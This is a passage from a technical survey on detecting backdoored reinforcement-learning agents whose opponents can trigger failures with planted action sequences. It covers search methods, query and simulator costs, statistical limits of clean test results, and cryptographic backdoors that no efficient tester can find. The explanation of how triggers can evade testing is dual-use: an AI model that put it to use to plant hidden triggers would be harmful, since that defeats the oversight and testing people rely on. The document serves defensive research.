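Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the strict levels with gradual weights. If f(x) is the safety score of a run, γ is the score that counts as failure and ρ₀(x) is the run's original probability density, its weight in round k is

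$$\rho_k(x) = \rho_0(x)\, \exp\!\big(\beta_k \min(0,\; \gamma - f(x))\big)$$

A failing run keeps its full weight. Other runs lose more weight the further they are from failure, and this reduction grows as β_k increases from round to round. The method also uses gradients of the safety score to move runs towards failure, and trains a neural network to make neighbouring rounds easier to compare.

The researchers gave each method the same number of simulator runs, 50,000 to 100,000 depending on the experiment. The table shows the average squared error of the estimates, relative to the true failure rate. An error of 1 means the estimate is typically off by as much as the rate itself. For the two racing agents, the figures cover only the variation between repeated trials.

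| System | True failure rate per 100,000 runs | Random sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing agent B | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Splitting worked very well for the rocket, even though the search covered 100 numbers describing the wind. It did worse than random sampling for the hill-climbing car, whose failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is hard to follow by making small changes. A trigger could well occupy a similar region. Average results reveal little about how often an agent fails. The two racing agents had mean rewards of 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

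Neural bridge sampling did best throughout, but it needs gradients. The racing simulator provided none, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the safety score and used the model's gradients instead. Their model covered the 24 numbers that determine the shape of a track. A defender's model would have to cover the 170 numbers in a humanoid's ten-step action sequence, and if it were fitted to runs without the trigger, it would contain no information about the trigger.

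A sharp trigger could also make this method underestimate the risk. If every run in a round has the same safety score, all of them lose weight equally, and the procedure multiplies its running estimate by a fixed fraction. With a fraction of one tenth, the estimate would fall to one in a million after six rounds, although no run had come any closer to failure. The published procedure stops only when enough runs have failed, so it would continue indefinitely. A tester who ran out of time and used the latest estimate would wrongly conclude that the agent was extremely safe. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee of accuracy does not apply here, because it requires that repeated small changes can reach every region where the agent fails.

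Even an accurate estimate of the failure probability would not show whether an agent has a backdoor. Suppose the agent falls without a trigger in one run in 10,000, and the trigger causes a fall in one more run per million. This raises the total by only 1%, well within the error of the estimate. The defender would have to examine the failing sequences, and only about one in 100 of them would contain the trigger.

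### Splitting and planted triggers in image classifiers

In *REStore*, Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024) used splitting to find triggers planted in image classifiers rather than reinforcement-learning agents. Their method tests whether a classifier has a backdoor, reconstructs the trigger and uses it to clean suspicious images before the classifier processes them. They tried it on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces. It needs only the classifier's outputs, which can be raw scores, probabilities or just the top label.

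Splitting does not work with a yes-or-no signal, but a tester who sees only the top label can still get a graded score by putting the same patch on many images and counting how many change label. *DeBackdoor*, another black-box method for classifiers, searches for triggers using a smoothed version of this success rate, and its developers report almost perfect detection.

A defender could apply the same idea to agents by playing one opponent sequence from 100 starting positions and scoring it by the share of runs that end in a fall. Each sequence would then need 100 runs, so the six-level example would take 600,000 runs instead of 6,000. The score would also be zero for every sequence too different from the trigger to have any effect.

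### Learning from weaker agents

A fully trained agent seldom fails, but it fails often while it is still learning. Uesato and colleagues used those early failures to train a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely an agent is to fail. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

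They tested five agents in each of two settings. In a driving simulator, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall was a failure. The predictor needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For a humanoid that had to stay standing from a random posture, it needed 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. The median reductions in episodes were 198-fold and 3,100-fold.

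Training the humanoid had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would need more episodes than that for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. Random testing took 77 hours of computer time on average to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes once it had been trained for 70 minutes. A simpler method, replaying the starting postures that had caused falls during the agent's training, usually beat random testing. For one humanoid it found no falls, because the agent had learned to handle all of those postures.

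The predictor also helps estimate how often an agent fails. In a method called importance sampling, the tester picks risky starts more often than they would occur in normal use and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If a start is 100 times more common in the test than in use, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. For the humanoid, this cut the number of runs needed from 510,000 to 15,000 for an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) combines the same correction with adaptive stress testing, using the failures found by stress testing to decide which conditions to sample more often.

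All this depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a predictor that splits into two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta)$$

where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is how prone agent θ is to failure. A weak agent fails often enough to reveal which conditions are difficult, and the same conditions are the best ones to try on the strong agent.

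A backdoor adds a separate term b(x, θ), which is zero for every agent without the backdoor. Failures of those agents therefore contain no information about b. The predictor can learn from them that a steep lean is dangerous for a humanoid, but the trigger may be a harmless-looking bend of the opponent's arm. The predictor would rate that movement as safe and steer the tests away from it, whereas random testing would leave the trigger its small natural chance of appearing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures are nothing like those of the related agents.

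The defender usually has no earlier versions of the agent, since the supplier keeps the training history. Adding random noise to the target agent's actions would produce a weaker version, but the noise would mainly make it lose its balance more often. Even if the supplier handed over earlier versions, the method needs more examples of triggered failure, and a half-trained Trojan agent would probably provide fewer because it would respond to the trigger less reliably than the finished one.

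### Untested on Trojan agents

No one seems to have published a test of adaptive stress testing, splitting or learned failure predictors on an agent with a planted action-sequence trigger. Chen and colleagues included none of these methods in their comparison, and they list REStore as a defence that covers altered inputs but not triggers performed by an opponent.

Splitting is the most promising of the three methods to try first. On Chen and colleagues' humanoids, random search found a working sequence about once in 33,000 episodes, so five batches of 1,000 episodes should be enough for splitting to find one if it has guidance all the way. The tree search usually needed at most 1,000 episodes, so splitting would probably not be faster, but it would estimate what share of all sequences make the agent fail, which the tree search does not.

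Experience with testing cars suggests that long triggers would be difficult to find. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, reports that practitioners already use techniques similar to subset simulation and regard the large number of variables in a scenario as the key limitation. A 40-step action sequence for the ant has 320 variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) states that the usual falsification methods, including those based on reinforcement learning, explore only a limited part of the space of possible failures.

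## What a search costs in queries, simulator steps and time

How many sequences a blind search must try depends on what share of the possible sequences make the agent fail. Suppose a defender simplifies an ant opponent so that each of its eight joints can push fully one way, push fully the other way, or do nothing. A sequence of 25 steps, the default trigger length in Guo and colleagues' experiments, then involves 200 three-way choices, so there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible sequences. For a humanoid with 17 joints, there are about 10²⁰³.

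Chen and colleagues tried random action sequences on the ants, making up to 500,000 attempts of up to 60 steps each, and succeeded on 58.6% of seeds. Sequences other than the planted one almost certainly work too. The chance of hitting a particular 25-step trigger even once in those attempts is less than one in 10⁸⁸, even if it could begin anywhere in the 60 steps.

### How many sequences work

If the 1,000 episodes on each seed are independent and all the agents are alike, the success rates per seed correspond to hit rates per 100,000 episodes of about 90 for ants, 3 for humanoids and between 1 and 2 for the wireless network.

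These figures are only illustrative, because the agents differ. If half of the ant agents had a success rate of 35% and the other half 82%, which are one standard deviation below and above the average, the mean hit rate would be 11 in 10,000. The humanoid figure comes from about 15 successes, so the true rate could be from under 2 to about 5 in 100,000.

Chance failures explain little of the ant figure, because normally distributed scores would pass the ant threshold nearly 30 times less often. The trained Trojan ants must therefore respond to many sequences besides the planted one. On the three-level grid, a rate of 9 in 10,000 would mean about 10⁹² working sequences.

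The hit rates also suggest that only a few numbers in a sequence matter. If a backdoor activated whenever certain numbers each fell within the right tenth of their range, one such number would give a hit rate of 1 in 10, two would give 1 in 100, and so on. The ant rate would then correspond to about three of the 480 numbers in the full sequence, and the humanoid rate to four or five of 170.

In the first version of PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues found that failures declined gradually as they altered the planted trigger, and they called this trigger smoothness. It helps a search that is already near the trigger, but it does not explain why random search works. Even if each of the 200 numbers in an ant's trigger could vary over half its range, the region around the trigger would contain only about one sequence in 10⁶⁰, so the ants must also respond to sequences far from the planted one.

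The way Chen and colleagues chose their triggers may partly explain why they are easy to hit by chance. Some were random action sequences, so an agent may have learned to fail whenever its opponent acts randomly, which is what a random search makes the opponent do. Separate results for the hand-designed triggers would help settle this. A defender can't assume that an attacker's trigger will be as easy to hit by chance.

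### A lock that clicks

A guided search can succeed where a blind one would take too long, but only if the defender can tell when an attempt is partly correct. A lock with ten dials and four positions per dial has 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Without feedback, someone may have to try them all. If each dial clicks in its correct position, they can set the dials one at a time in at most 40 tries.

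The number of tries also depends on how detailed the feedback is. Suppose an ant has to match an exact 25-step trigger on the three-level grid. If the feedback showed when each joint was right at each step, 600 tries would be enough. If it showed only when all eight joints were right at once, each step would take up to 3⁸ = 6,561 tries and the whole sequence up to about 164,000. For a humanoid, a single step could take 129 million tries, so the search also needs feedback on partly correct movements within a step.

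With a real agent, the sign that a setting is right is a change in the agent's performance, which randomness can hide. If the right setting raises the chance of failure from 10% to 20%, the defender needs about 200 runs of each setting to detect the difference reliably, so the 40 tries require 8,000 rollouts. The defender does not need feedback at every step, however, since Plan2Cleanse also worked when the only reward was for winning or losing.

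### The reported costs

Chen and colleagues measured how many simulator steps each method used per trigger found. Guo and colleagues timed their search on an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018.

| Method and measure | Humanoids | Ants |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, steps per trigger | 46 | 384 |
| Trained opponent, steps per trigger | 765 | 1,296 |
| Trained opponent, time for 1,000 iterations | 154 minutes | 138 minutes |
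| Trained opponent, time for 2,500 iterations | 381 minutes | 357 minutes |

By the first measure, the tree search is about 17 times as efficient as training an opponent on humanoids and 3.4 times as efficient on ants. The times cannot be converted into steps because they refer to iterations, each of which can contain many rollouts.

Guo and colleagues' 1,000 iterations probably used far more simulation than 1,000 episodes. Each iteration took 8 to 9 seconds. If it contained only one rollout of 60 or 90 steps, the simulator and both agents would have run at 7 to 11 steps a second, which is implausibly slow. PPO also normally collects a batch of experience before each update. Chen and colleagues compare their 1,000-episode result with the original curve as if iterations and episodes were the same unit, so the agreement they report between the curves is weak evidence that their rerun matches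 the original.

### What the averages leave out

Chen and colleagues describe 46 steps as the average number of interactions required to discover a valid trigger. A humanoid candidate lasts ten steps, so 46 steps is fewer than five attempts. But a tree search has almost nothing to guide its first few attempts, and only about one in 33,000 random attempts on humanoids succeeds. Finding the first trigger must usually take many more than 46 steps.

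The figure of 46 steps makes more sense as the total number of steps divided by the number of triggers found. After its first success, the search keeps returning to the same region and finds many similar sequences in few additional steps. At 46 steps per trigger, a search of 1,000 ten-step episodes would find about 217 triggers. That many would help with repairing the agent, but a verdict on whether the agent has a trigger depends on how many steps it takes to find the first one.

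A defender can put an upper limit on the number of simulator steps a search takes. A tree search of 1,000 full-length episodes takes 10,000 steps for humanoids and 60,000 for ants. With its 50-step wait, PolicyCleanse takes 60,000 for humanoids and 90,000 for ants. The next table divides these limits by the success rate per seed. The calculation assumes that every search runs to its limit, that random search uses sequences of the same length as the tree search, and that Chen and colleagues kept PolicyCleanse's original wait.

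| Method | Steps per successful seed, humanoids | Steps per successful seed, ants |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10,000 | 63,000 |
| Trained opponent | 99,000 | 151,000 |
| Random search | 333,000 | 102,000 |

These totals include the failed seeds, which an average over triggers can hide. The tree search still has the lowest total, but on ants the total for random search is less than twice as high, and training an opponent has a higher total than either. Stopping at the first success would reduce all the totals, probably most for the tree search, since Chen and colleagues report that its success rate rises quickly.

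Checking the results takes additional simulator steps. Setting the ant threshold requires 500 reference runs of 60 steps each, or 30,000 steps, half as many as a full search. Replaying a ten-step humanoid candidate 20 times takes only 200 steps, but replaying all 217 candidates would take about 43,000, four times as many as the search itself. A defender who only wants to know whether the agent has a trigger can replay just the best few.

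The defender also has to choose the search's settings, including the acting time and the failure threshold. In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues based these two partly on observations of a separate set of Trojan agents. A defender who moves to a new game may have to build such agents first, along with clean ones to measure false alarms. Running the search on 50 clean agents takes at least 50 times as much computation as running it on one suspect agent.

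Multiple seeds also add computing time. If the reported times are for a single seed, 2,000 iterations on an ant would take just under five hours, and 25 seeds run one after another would take about five days. The seeds are independent, so a defender with more machines can run them at the same time. Repairing an agent takes nearly two more hours with parallel computation.

### Returning to an earlier moment

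A tree search repeatedly returns to earlier states, and saving and restoring the physics to do this is routine. *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a guide from MagBotSim, a simulation package built on MuJoCo, shows how to copy the state into a list of numbers and load it later. *Checkpoints and simulation state*, from the Genesis World simulator, describes the operation as fast and as the basis of episode resets in reinforcement learning.

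The defender has to save a recurrent agent's memory separately, but that memory is small. Guo and colleagues' Trojan agents have two LSTM layers of 128 units, and each unit carries two numbers from one step to the next, so the memory adds 512 numbers to each node in the tree.

If the defender resets the robots between rollouts but not the agent's memory, the search can produce false triggers. After a rollout activates the backdoor, the agent may still be failing when the next sequence begins, and the search will then record that sequence as a trigger even if it is harmless. Wang and colleagues estimate that an LSTM's memory can last long enough to affect dozens of ten-step sequences.

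Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal model by including the trigger status in the state, so a search can begin from any intermediate state. In practice, this works only if each saved state includes the agent's memory.

If a customer of a query service has to replay the opening moves instead, 1,000 expansions at an average depth of 30 steps add 30,000 steps. With 60-step sequences, finishing the rollouts already takes about 30,000 steps, so replaying doubles the total to about 60,000. The step limits in the table above allow for this because they include every step from the start of each sequence.

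Replaying the opponent's actions leads back to exactly the same state only if the defender controls the random draws, as in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), where the tester's actions fix everything random in the simulation. If a service draws the agent's actions at random, the agent may lean slightly differently the second time, so the search continues from a similar state. The defender can treat each node as a list of opponent actions and average several replays, but five replays take about five times as many queries and simulator steps as one.

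### Rate limits and physical systems

The agent has to choose an action at every simulator step, so each step normally requires one query. If a service answered 20 queries a second, the 10,000 steps of a humanoid tree search would take about 8 minutes, the 60,000 steps of an ant search would take 50 minutes, and the 333,000 steps of random search on a humanoid would take 4.6 hours. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the same searches would take 10 days, 2 months and 11 months.

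Running several sessions at once, if the service allows it, shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of queries. A defender with a fixed allowance should use the method that needs the fewest steps, even if it takes more computation between steps. The allowance also limits how rare a trigger the defender can expect to find.

Testing a physical robot is much slower. Suppose each 60-step attempt lasts three seconds and it takes a minute to lift the robot back to its starting position. A thousand attempts would take 17.5 hours. A random search that succeeds once in 33,000 attempts would take about 24 days of continuous work to find one trigger. Each success also makes the robot fall, which could damage it. Nobody can restore a physical robot to an exact earlier state, so a tree search would have to start each attempt from the beginning.

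A live wireless network is faster but has real users. Chen and colleagues put the time available for a control decision in such a network at 10 milliseconds to one second. A search of 1,000 ten-step sequences would take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours, and every successful attempt would disconnect a user's phone. For both robots and networks, it makes sense to search in a simulator and try only the best few sequences on the real system.

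The search has the least time when it must run while the agent is working. Plan2Cleanse also has a protective mode, which simulates alternatives to the agent's next action when the opponent does something close to a known trigger. Each decision takes about 2,000 simulator steps for a humanoid and 50 for the wireless network. On a desktop with an RTX 4070 Ti graphics card, a decision for the wireless network took 26 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues call this well within the available time, but it would be too slow for a network that needs an answer in 10 milliseconds.

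### How fast simulators run

Simulators can now run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics card. As of August 2026, MuJoCo's documentation lists 3.35 million steps per second for a humanoid in MuJoCo Warp, a version for NVIDIA cards, and 2.96 million when a program calls MuJoCo Warp through JAX, a machine-learning library. In an older comparison, the standard version of MuJoCo reached 650,000 steps per second on an Apple M3 Max and 1.8 million on a 64-core AMD processor.

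At 3.35 million steps per second, simulating the physics for 500 humanoid searches, each with 1,000 ten-step episodes, would take 1.5 seconds. Running the agent's network adds to this, but the network is small. A two-layer LSTM of the size Guo and colleagues used needs about 400,000 multiplications per action, or 1.3 trillion per second at full speed, which a modern graphics card can handle.

This speed makes blind search more useful than its low hit rates suggest. In one hour, the simulator could run about 1.2 billion ten-step attempts, enough for a 95% chance of finding a trigger that works once in 400 million random attempts. Such a trigger is about 12,000 times rarer than the humanoid triggers in the experiments. Faster hardware would help only a little beyond that, because a trigger that requires three more numbers, each right to within a tenth of its range, would take a thousand times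 as many attempts to find.

The race would run more slowly than the benchmark, which has only one humanoid. Two robots can touch each other as well as the ground, and the documentation reports that throughput falls with more humanoids in a scene. Games that run several physics updates per agent decision are proportionally slower.

The gain also depends on the search method. Random search, splitting and opponent training can use thousands of rollouts at once, but a tree search uses each result to choose what to try next. According to its documentation, MuJoCo Warp is built for total throughput, and a single step takes longer than in standard MuJoCo. An older version for JAX could be ten times slower than standard MuJoCo on a single scene. A defender can still use a graphics card well by running hundreds of separate tree searches in parallel, one for each seed.

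### When the simulator is wrong

Fast simulation loses some precision. MuJoCo Warp stores numbers in single precision, while standard MuJoCo uses double precision by default, so the two can give different results. On a graphics card, even two runs of the same code can differ slightly. Running MuJoCo Warp on an ordinary processor makes the results repeatable but loses most of the speed.

Restoring a saved state can also introduce small errors. According to Genesis World's *Checkpoints*, saving and loading in 32-bit precision may reduce accuracy by about 0.000002. If that error doubled every five steps, it would be below 0.00001 after 10 steps but about 0.008 after 60. Short humanoid sequences should therefore replay well, while long ant sequences may drift, especially when the robots are in contact.

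Some ways of speeding up a simulation are unsuitable for a trigger search. The MuJoCo documentation suggests leaving out unnecessary contacts in the JAX version. Its example is a humanoid task that resets as soon as the robot starts to fall, so the robot does not need full contact with the floor. But a defender searching for triggers is looking for that fall, and the rewards after it would be meaningless without proper floor contact.

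MuJoCo Warp also reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts. If a scene exceeds it, the simulation's behaviour is undefined. Tangled robots produce many contacts, so overflow is most likely during the failures that the search is meant to cause. A search that maximises failure could therefore exploit this error instead of finding a backdoor. The simulator records when a limit has been exceeded, and the defender should discard those runs.

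Inaccurate physics can make a search report a false trigger or miss a real one. A sequence may make the agent fall only because the simulated floor is too slippery, or a real trigger may have no effect because the simulated opponent moves slightly wrongly. Chen and colleagues argue that Plan2Cleanse can tolerate moderate inaccuracies because its protective mode compares only short rollouts. They tested it with noisy rewards, which don't change the movements, so the effect of inaccurate physics remains unknown.

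A defender can test for this by replaying each promising sequence with different values for friction, mass and joint strength. MuJoCo Warp can give every copy of a scene its own settings, and 100 variations of a ten-step sequence take only 1,000 steps. A sequence that works in most of them is unlikely to depend on one faulty setting. These replays cannot find a trigger that the search missed, so the defender should also run some complete searches with altered settings. Varying the settings would catch honest mistakes in the physics, but not necessarily deliberate tampering with the simulator.

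## What can be concluded when no trigger is found

When a search finds nothing, either the agent has no trigger or the search missed it. The more likely the search was to find a trigger if the agent had one, the more strongly the result suggests that there is none. A short formula gives that probability for a random search, but for a guided search the defender has to estimate it by running the same search on agents with known triggers.

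### Counting clean rollouts

Suppose each rollout has probability ε of activating the trigger and causing a failure that the tester notices. As with independent seeds, the probability that m independent rollouts all miss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

The tester chooses an acceptable probability of missing the trigger, η. The right-hand side falls to η when

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

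To have a 95% chance of finding the trigger, the tester needs about 3/ε rollouts, because η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. For a 99% chance, the tester needs about 4.6/ε. The first hit comes after 1/ε rollouts on average, but a tester who ran only that many would miss the trigger about 37% of the time.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a trigger that fires once in 1,000 queries, for which the formula gives 2,996 queries at 95%. The theorem states that this many queries are required, but its proof shows only that they are sufficient. The exact minimum is ln η / ln(1 − ε), which rounds up to 2,995, so the error makes no practical difference.

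For random search on the humanoids that Chen and colleagues tested, ε is about 3 in 100,000. A defender would need about 98,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of finding such a trigger and about 151,000 for a 99% chance.

If m rollouts produce no failure, the same formula lets the tester exclude, at 95% confidence, any ε above about 3/m. A clean run of 100,000 rollouts excludes rates above about 3 in 100,000. If ε were higher than that, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%. The 95% is not the probability that the agent is free of triggers, which also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test.

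Even a rate below the limit can matter if the agent plays many games. After 100,000 clean rollouts, an agent with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 could still fail about three times in its next 100,000 games, even if nobody attacks it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates for a related problem, in which an AI agent has a limited number of attempts at a multi-step task and the tester wants to bound its chance of success.

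### What counts as one trial

The formula applies only to independent trials, which are easy to overcount in a simulator. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, counts each episode as one trial and notes that frames and correlated actions within an episode do not add independent trials. A thousand ten-step rollouts therefore count as 1,000 trials, even though they contain 10,000 steps.

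Reusing starting positions can also make the evidence weaker than it looks. Suppose a trigger works from only 5% of starting positions. A tester who runs 10,000 rollouts from each of ten positions has a 60% chance of having picked ten from which it never works, in which case none of the 100,000 rollouts could reveal it. Drawing a new starting position for every rollout avoids this.

Some rollouts produce no usable result, for example because the simulator ran out of memory for contacts. Singh warns that if an attack affects which rollouts are usable, conclusions from the usable ones may not hold for all attempted rollouts. This could easily happen here, since tangled, falling robots are the most likely to exceed the contact limit. If a tester discards 200 of 100,000 rollouts and finds no failures in the rest, the discarded 200 could all have been failures. That failure rate would be nearly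 70 times the upper limit of 3 in 100,000 that the usable rollouts appear to set.

The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as failure. The formula for a clean run works only if untriggered agents almost never fail by the chosen rule. If losing the race counted as failure, a clean run would be impossible, and the tester would have to look for an increase in the loss rate. Singh calculates that for a task with a normal event rate of 45%, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 23,000 trials on average.

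### The tester's rate and the attacker's

The value of ε depends on the test as well as the agent. It is the product of three probabilities: that the tester draws a working sequence, that the sequence activates the backdoor from the current starting position, and that the failure rule detects the result. Suppose one random sequence in 10,000 works, but only from 70% of starting positions, and the agent then fails 40% of the time. That 40% is about the highest rate Guo and colleagues report for ants that stand still or move at random when triggered. ε is then 2.8 in 100,000, and the tester needs about 107,000 rollouts for 95% confidence. If a working sequence always led to a detected failure, 30,000 would be enough.

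The choice of sampler can greatly change how many attempts a tester needs to find a trigger. Suppose an ant's backdoor activates when all eight of its opponent's joints are within the middle tenth of their range for one step. A random action does this once in 100 million tries, so a tester would need about 300 million one-step attempts. A tester who included a motionless opponent would set off the backdoor in the first rollout.

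Chen and colleagues' control experiment shows that a clean result can be misleading. Their Trojan agents all had backdoors but produced no detections when they faced only normal play. If treated as independent trials, 500,000 such episodes would exclude rates above 6 in a million. That bound applies only to normal play, so it does not rule out a backdoor that an attacker could trigger by playing differently.

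The attacker knows the trigger and can perform it in every game, so the probability of failure in an attacked game depends on how reliably the trigger works. A tester's small ε does not bound that probability. A random test that finds no trigger does put an upper bound on how often opponents who move like the tester's sampler will set off the backdoor by accident. It also makes a trigger that responds to many different movements unlikely, because random sequences would probably have included one that worked.

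### Clean results from a guided search

A guided search chooses each sequence using the results of earlier ones, so its episodes are not independent trials. The natural unit is one whole search from one seed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that applies to any such procedure. Let q₁ be the probability that one search reports a trigger in a Trojan agent, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in a clean agent. After n independent searches that report nothing, the odds that the agent is a Trojan change by a factor of

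$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a wireless agent has a backdoor of the least responsive kind that Chen and colleagues tested. Plan2Cleanse found these backdoors on 73.5% of seeds and reported none in clean agents, so one search that finds nothing multiplies the odds by 0.265 and reduces the probability to 2.9%. Three such searches reduce it to 0.2%. PolicyCleanse succeeded on only 12.1% of seeds, so one search that finds nothing would reduce the probability only to 8.9%.

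Finding no trigger is evidence that an agent is clean only if the search succeeds more often on Trojan agents than on clean ones. Kaur notes that if a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence either way. A trigger search could come close to this if it ran long enough to find natural weaknesses in most clean agents. If a procedure instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one run that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response in a fixed test for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

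These calculations depend on having Trojan agents that resemble the suspect one. The q₁ of 73.5% comes from backdoors planted by one method, and a different kind of backdoor may have a q₁ close to zero.

### Limits for a tester who draws inputs at random

Srivastava asks how large an error a tester must risk when trying to estimate how harmful a model will be after deployment. The model receives a loss between 0 and 1 on each input. L is the difference between its average loss on triggered and untriggered inputs, and δ is the probability of a triggered input in deployment. A passive tester draws m inputs at random from a test distribution, in which the trigger has probability ε. For any method of estimation, the worst-case average error is at least

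$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

This comes from comparing a safe model with a Trojan model that behaves identically except when triggered. Their deployment risks differ by δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the tester sees no triggered input and so cannot tell which model it is. Any estimate must be wrong by at least half of δL for one of the two models, and the tester has an even chance of testing that model. Multiplying these two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

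Suppose the trigger appears in a test rollout with probability ε = 0.000001, and the tester runs m = 100,000 rollouts. Suppose also that δ and L are both 1, meaning that every deployed game contains the trigger and the agent always fails completely. Then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the error is at least about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 3 million rollouts, the bound falls to about 0.012.

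The true limit on the average error is 0.5, twice the 0.25 that Srivastava's argument gives. If the two models look identical, a tester who estimates the risk as 0 or 1 is wrong by 1 in half of cases, and a tester who estimates it as 0.5 is always wrong by 0.5, so the average error is the same either way.

### Limits for a tester who adapts

An adaptive tester, such as the tree search, chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. To bound such a tester's chance of finding a trigger, Srivastava uses a randomly chosen hash function that assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m different inputs are independent, so the tester can't use earlier misses to predict where the triggers are. Each new input has probability ε of being a trigger however the tester chooses it, and the chance that any of m inputs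 is a trigger is at most mε. If ε is one in a million and the tester makes 100,000 queries, that chance is at most 10%.

The matching bound on the error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

In the example, the bound is only 0.000000225 because the backdoor hardly ever does any harm, not because adaptive testing is far safer. The hash function scatters the triggers at random, so ordinary users who do not know where they are will also hit them only about once in a million attempts on average. The safe and Trojan models therefore differ in deployment risk by only about εL, and a tester who cannot tell them apart makes only a tiny error.

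The risk is large only if someone in deployment knows how to produce the triggers. An attacker who planted the backdoor has this knowledge, which Srivastava calls privileged information. If that attacker uses the trigger in a share δ of games, the difference in risk becomes δL, while the tester's chance of hitting a trigger is still at most mε. The same argument would then give an error of at least (δL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.225 in the example. The adaptive tester would do no better than the passive one.

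Srivastava builds the hash function from a polynomial with m coefficients, which is a practical drawback for the attacker. A model meant to withstand 100,000 queries would have to store 100,000 numbers, and the guarantee would not cover any further queries. With cryptography, the attacker can use a short key and still resist many more queries.

### Triggers protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature. The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker controls the output; otherwise, the classifier gives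 its ordinary answer.

One example is a bank that outsources the training of a classifier for loan applications. The supplier could sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that encode a valid signature and guarantee approval. The bank's accuracy tests would look normal because valid signatures almost never occur by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key length. The result holds even if the tester can read the classifier's code, although such a tester might notice the signature check. The proof relies on the standard but unproven cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

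A blind search would have no realistic chance of finding such a trigger. If activating it required matching 128 secret bits, the tester would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ random attempts on average. This would take about 3 × 10²⁵ years on a fast humanoid simulator that could make 1.2 billion attempts an hour.

Srivastava describes a related construction that uses a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. An input consists of two strings, x and π, and it is a trigger if f(π) = x. A random pair of n-bit strings satisfies this with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor can take any x and find a matching π, so every input can be a trigger and δ is 1.

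This construction works only if the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could choose any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. The signature scheme does not have this weakness, because being able to check a signature does not help anyone forge one.

Srivastava's proof also appears to have a gap. The definition of a one-way function guarantees only that f is hard to reverse for randomly chosen values, but the tester can choose both x and π. RSA in its simplest form, a standard trapdoor function, maps 1 to 1 for every key, so a tester who tried the pair (1, 1) would set off the backdoor immediately. Signatures avoid this problem because their security covers any message the tester chooses. The general conclusion therefore still holds, but Goldwasser and colleagues' construction supports it better.

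Results like these have led some researchers to give the defender a different task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the model's full description and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger as it arrives, not whether the whole model is clean. The attacker's method must work for a trigger drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Without that condition, defence can be impossible. For example, suppose the original function outputs 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker moves that point. Both functions have the same form, so the defender cannot tell which is the original.

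### From classifiers to agents in a simulator

A classifier takes one input and returns one output, whereas an agent acts over many steps. We can apply the results to the race by treating the starting position and the opponent's whole action sequence as one input, and whether the agent falls as the output. The limits based on counting then apply, since they depend only on the chance that an attempt contains a trigger.

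The simulator's rewards do not help the defender find a trigger that has no effect until it is complete. Saved states do not help either, because the defender could reach any of them by replaying the same opening moves.

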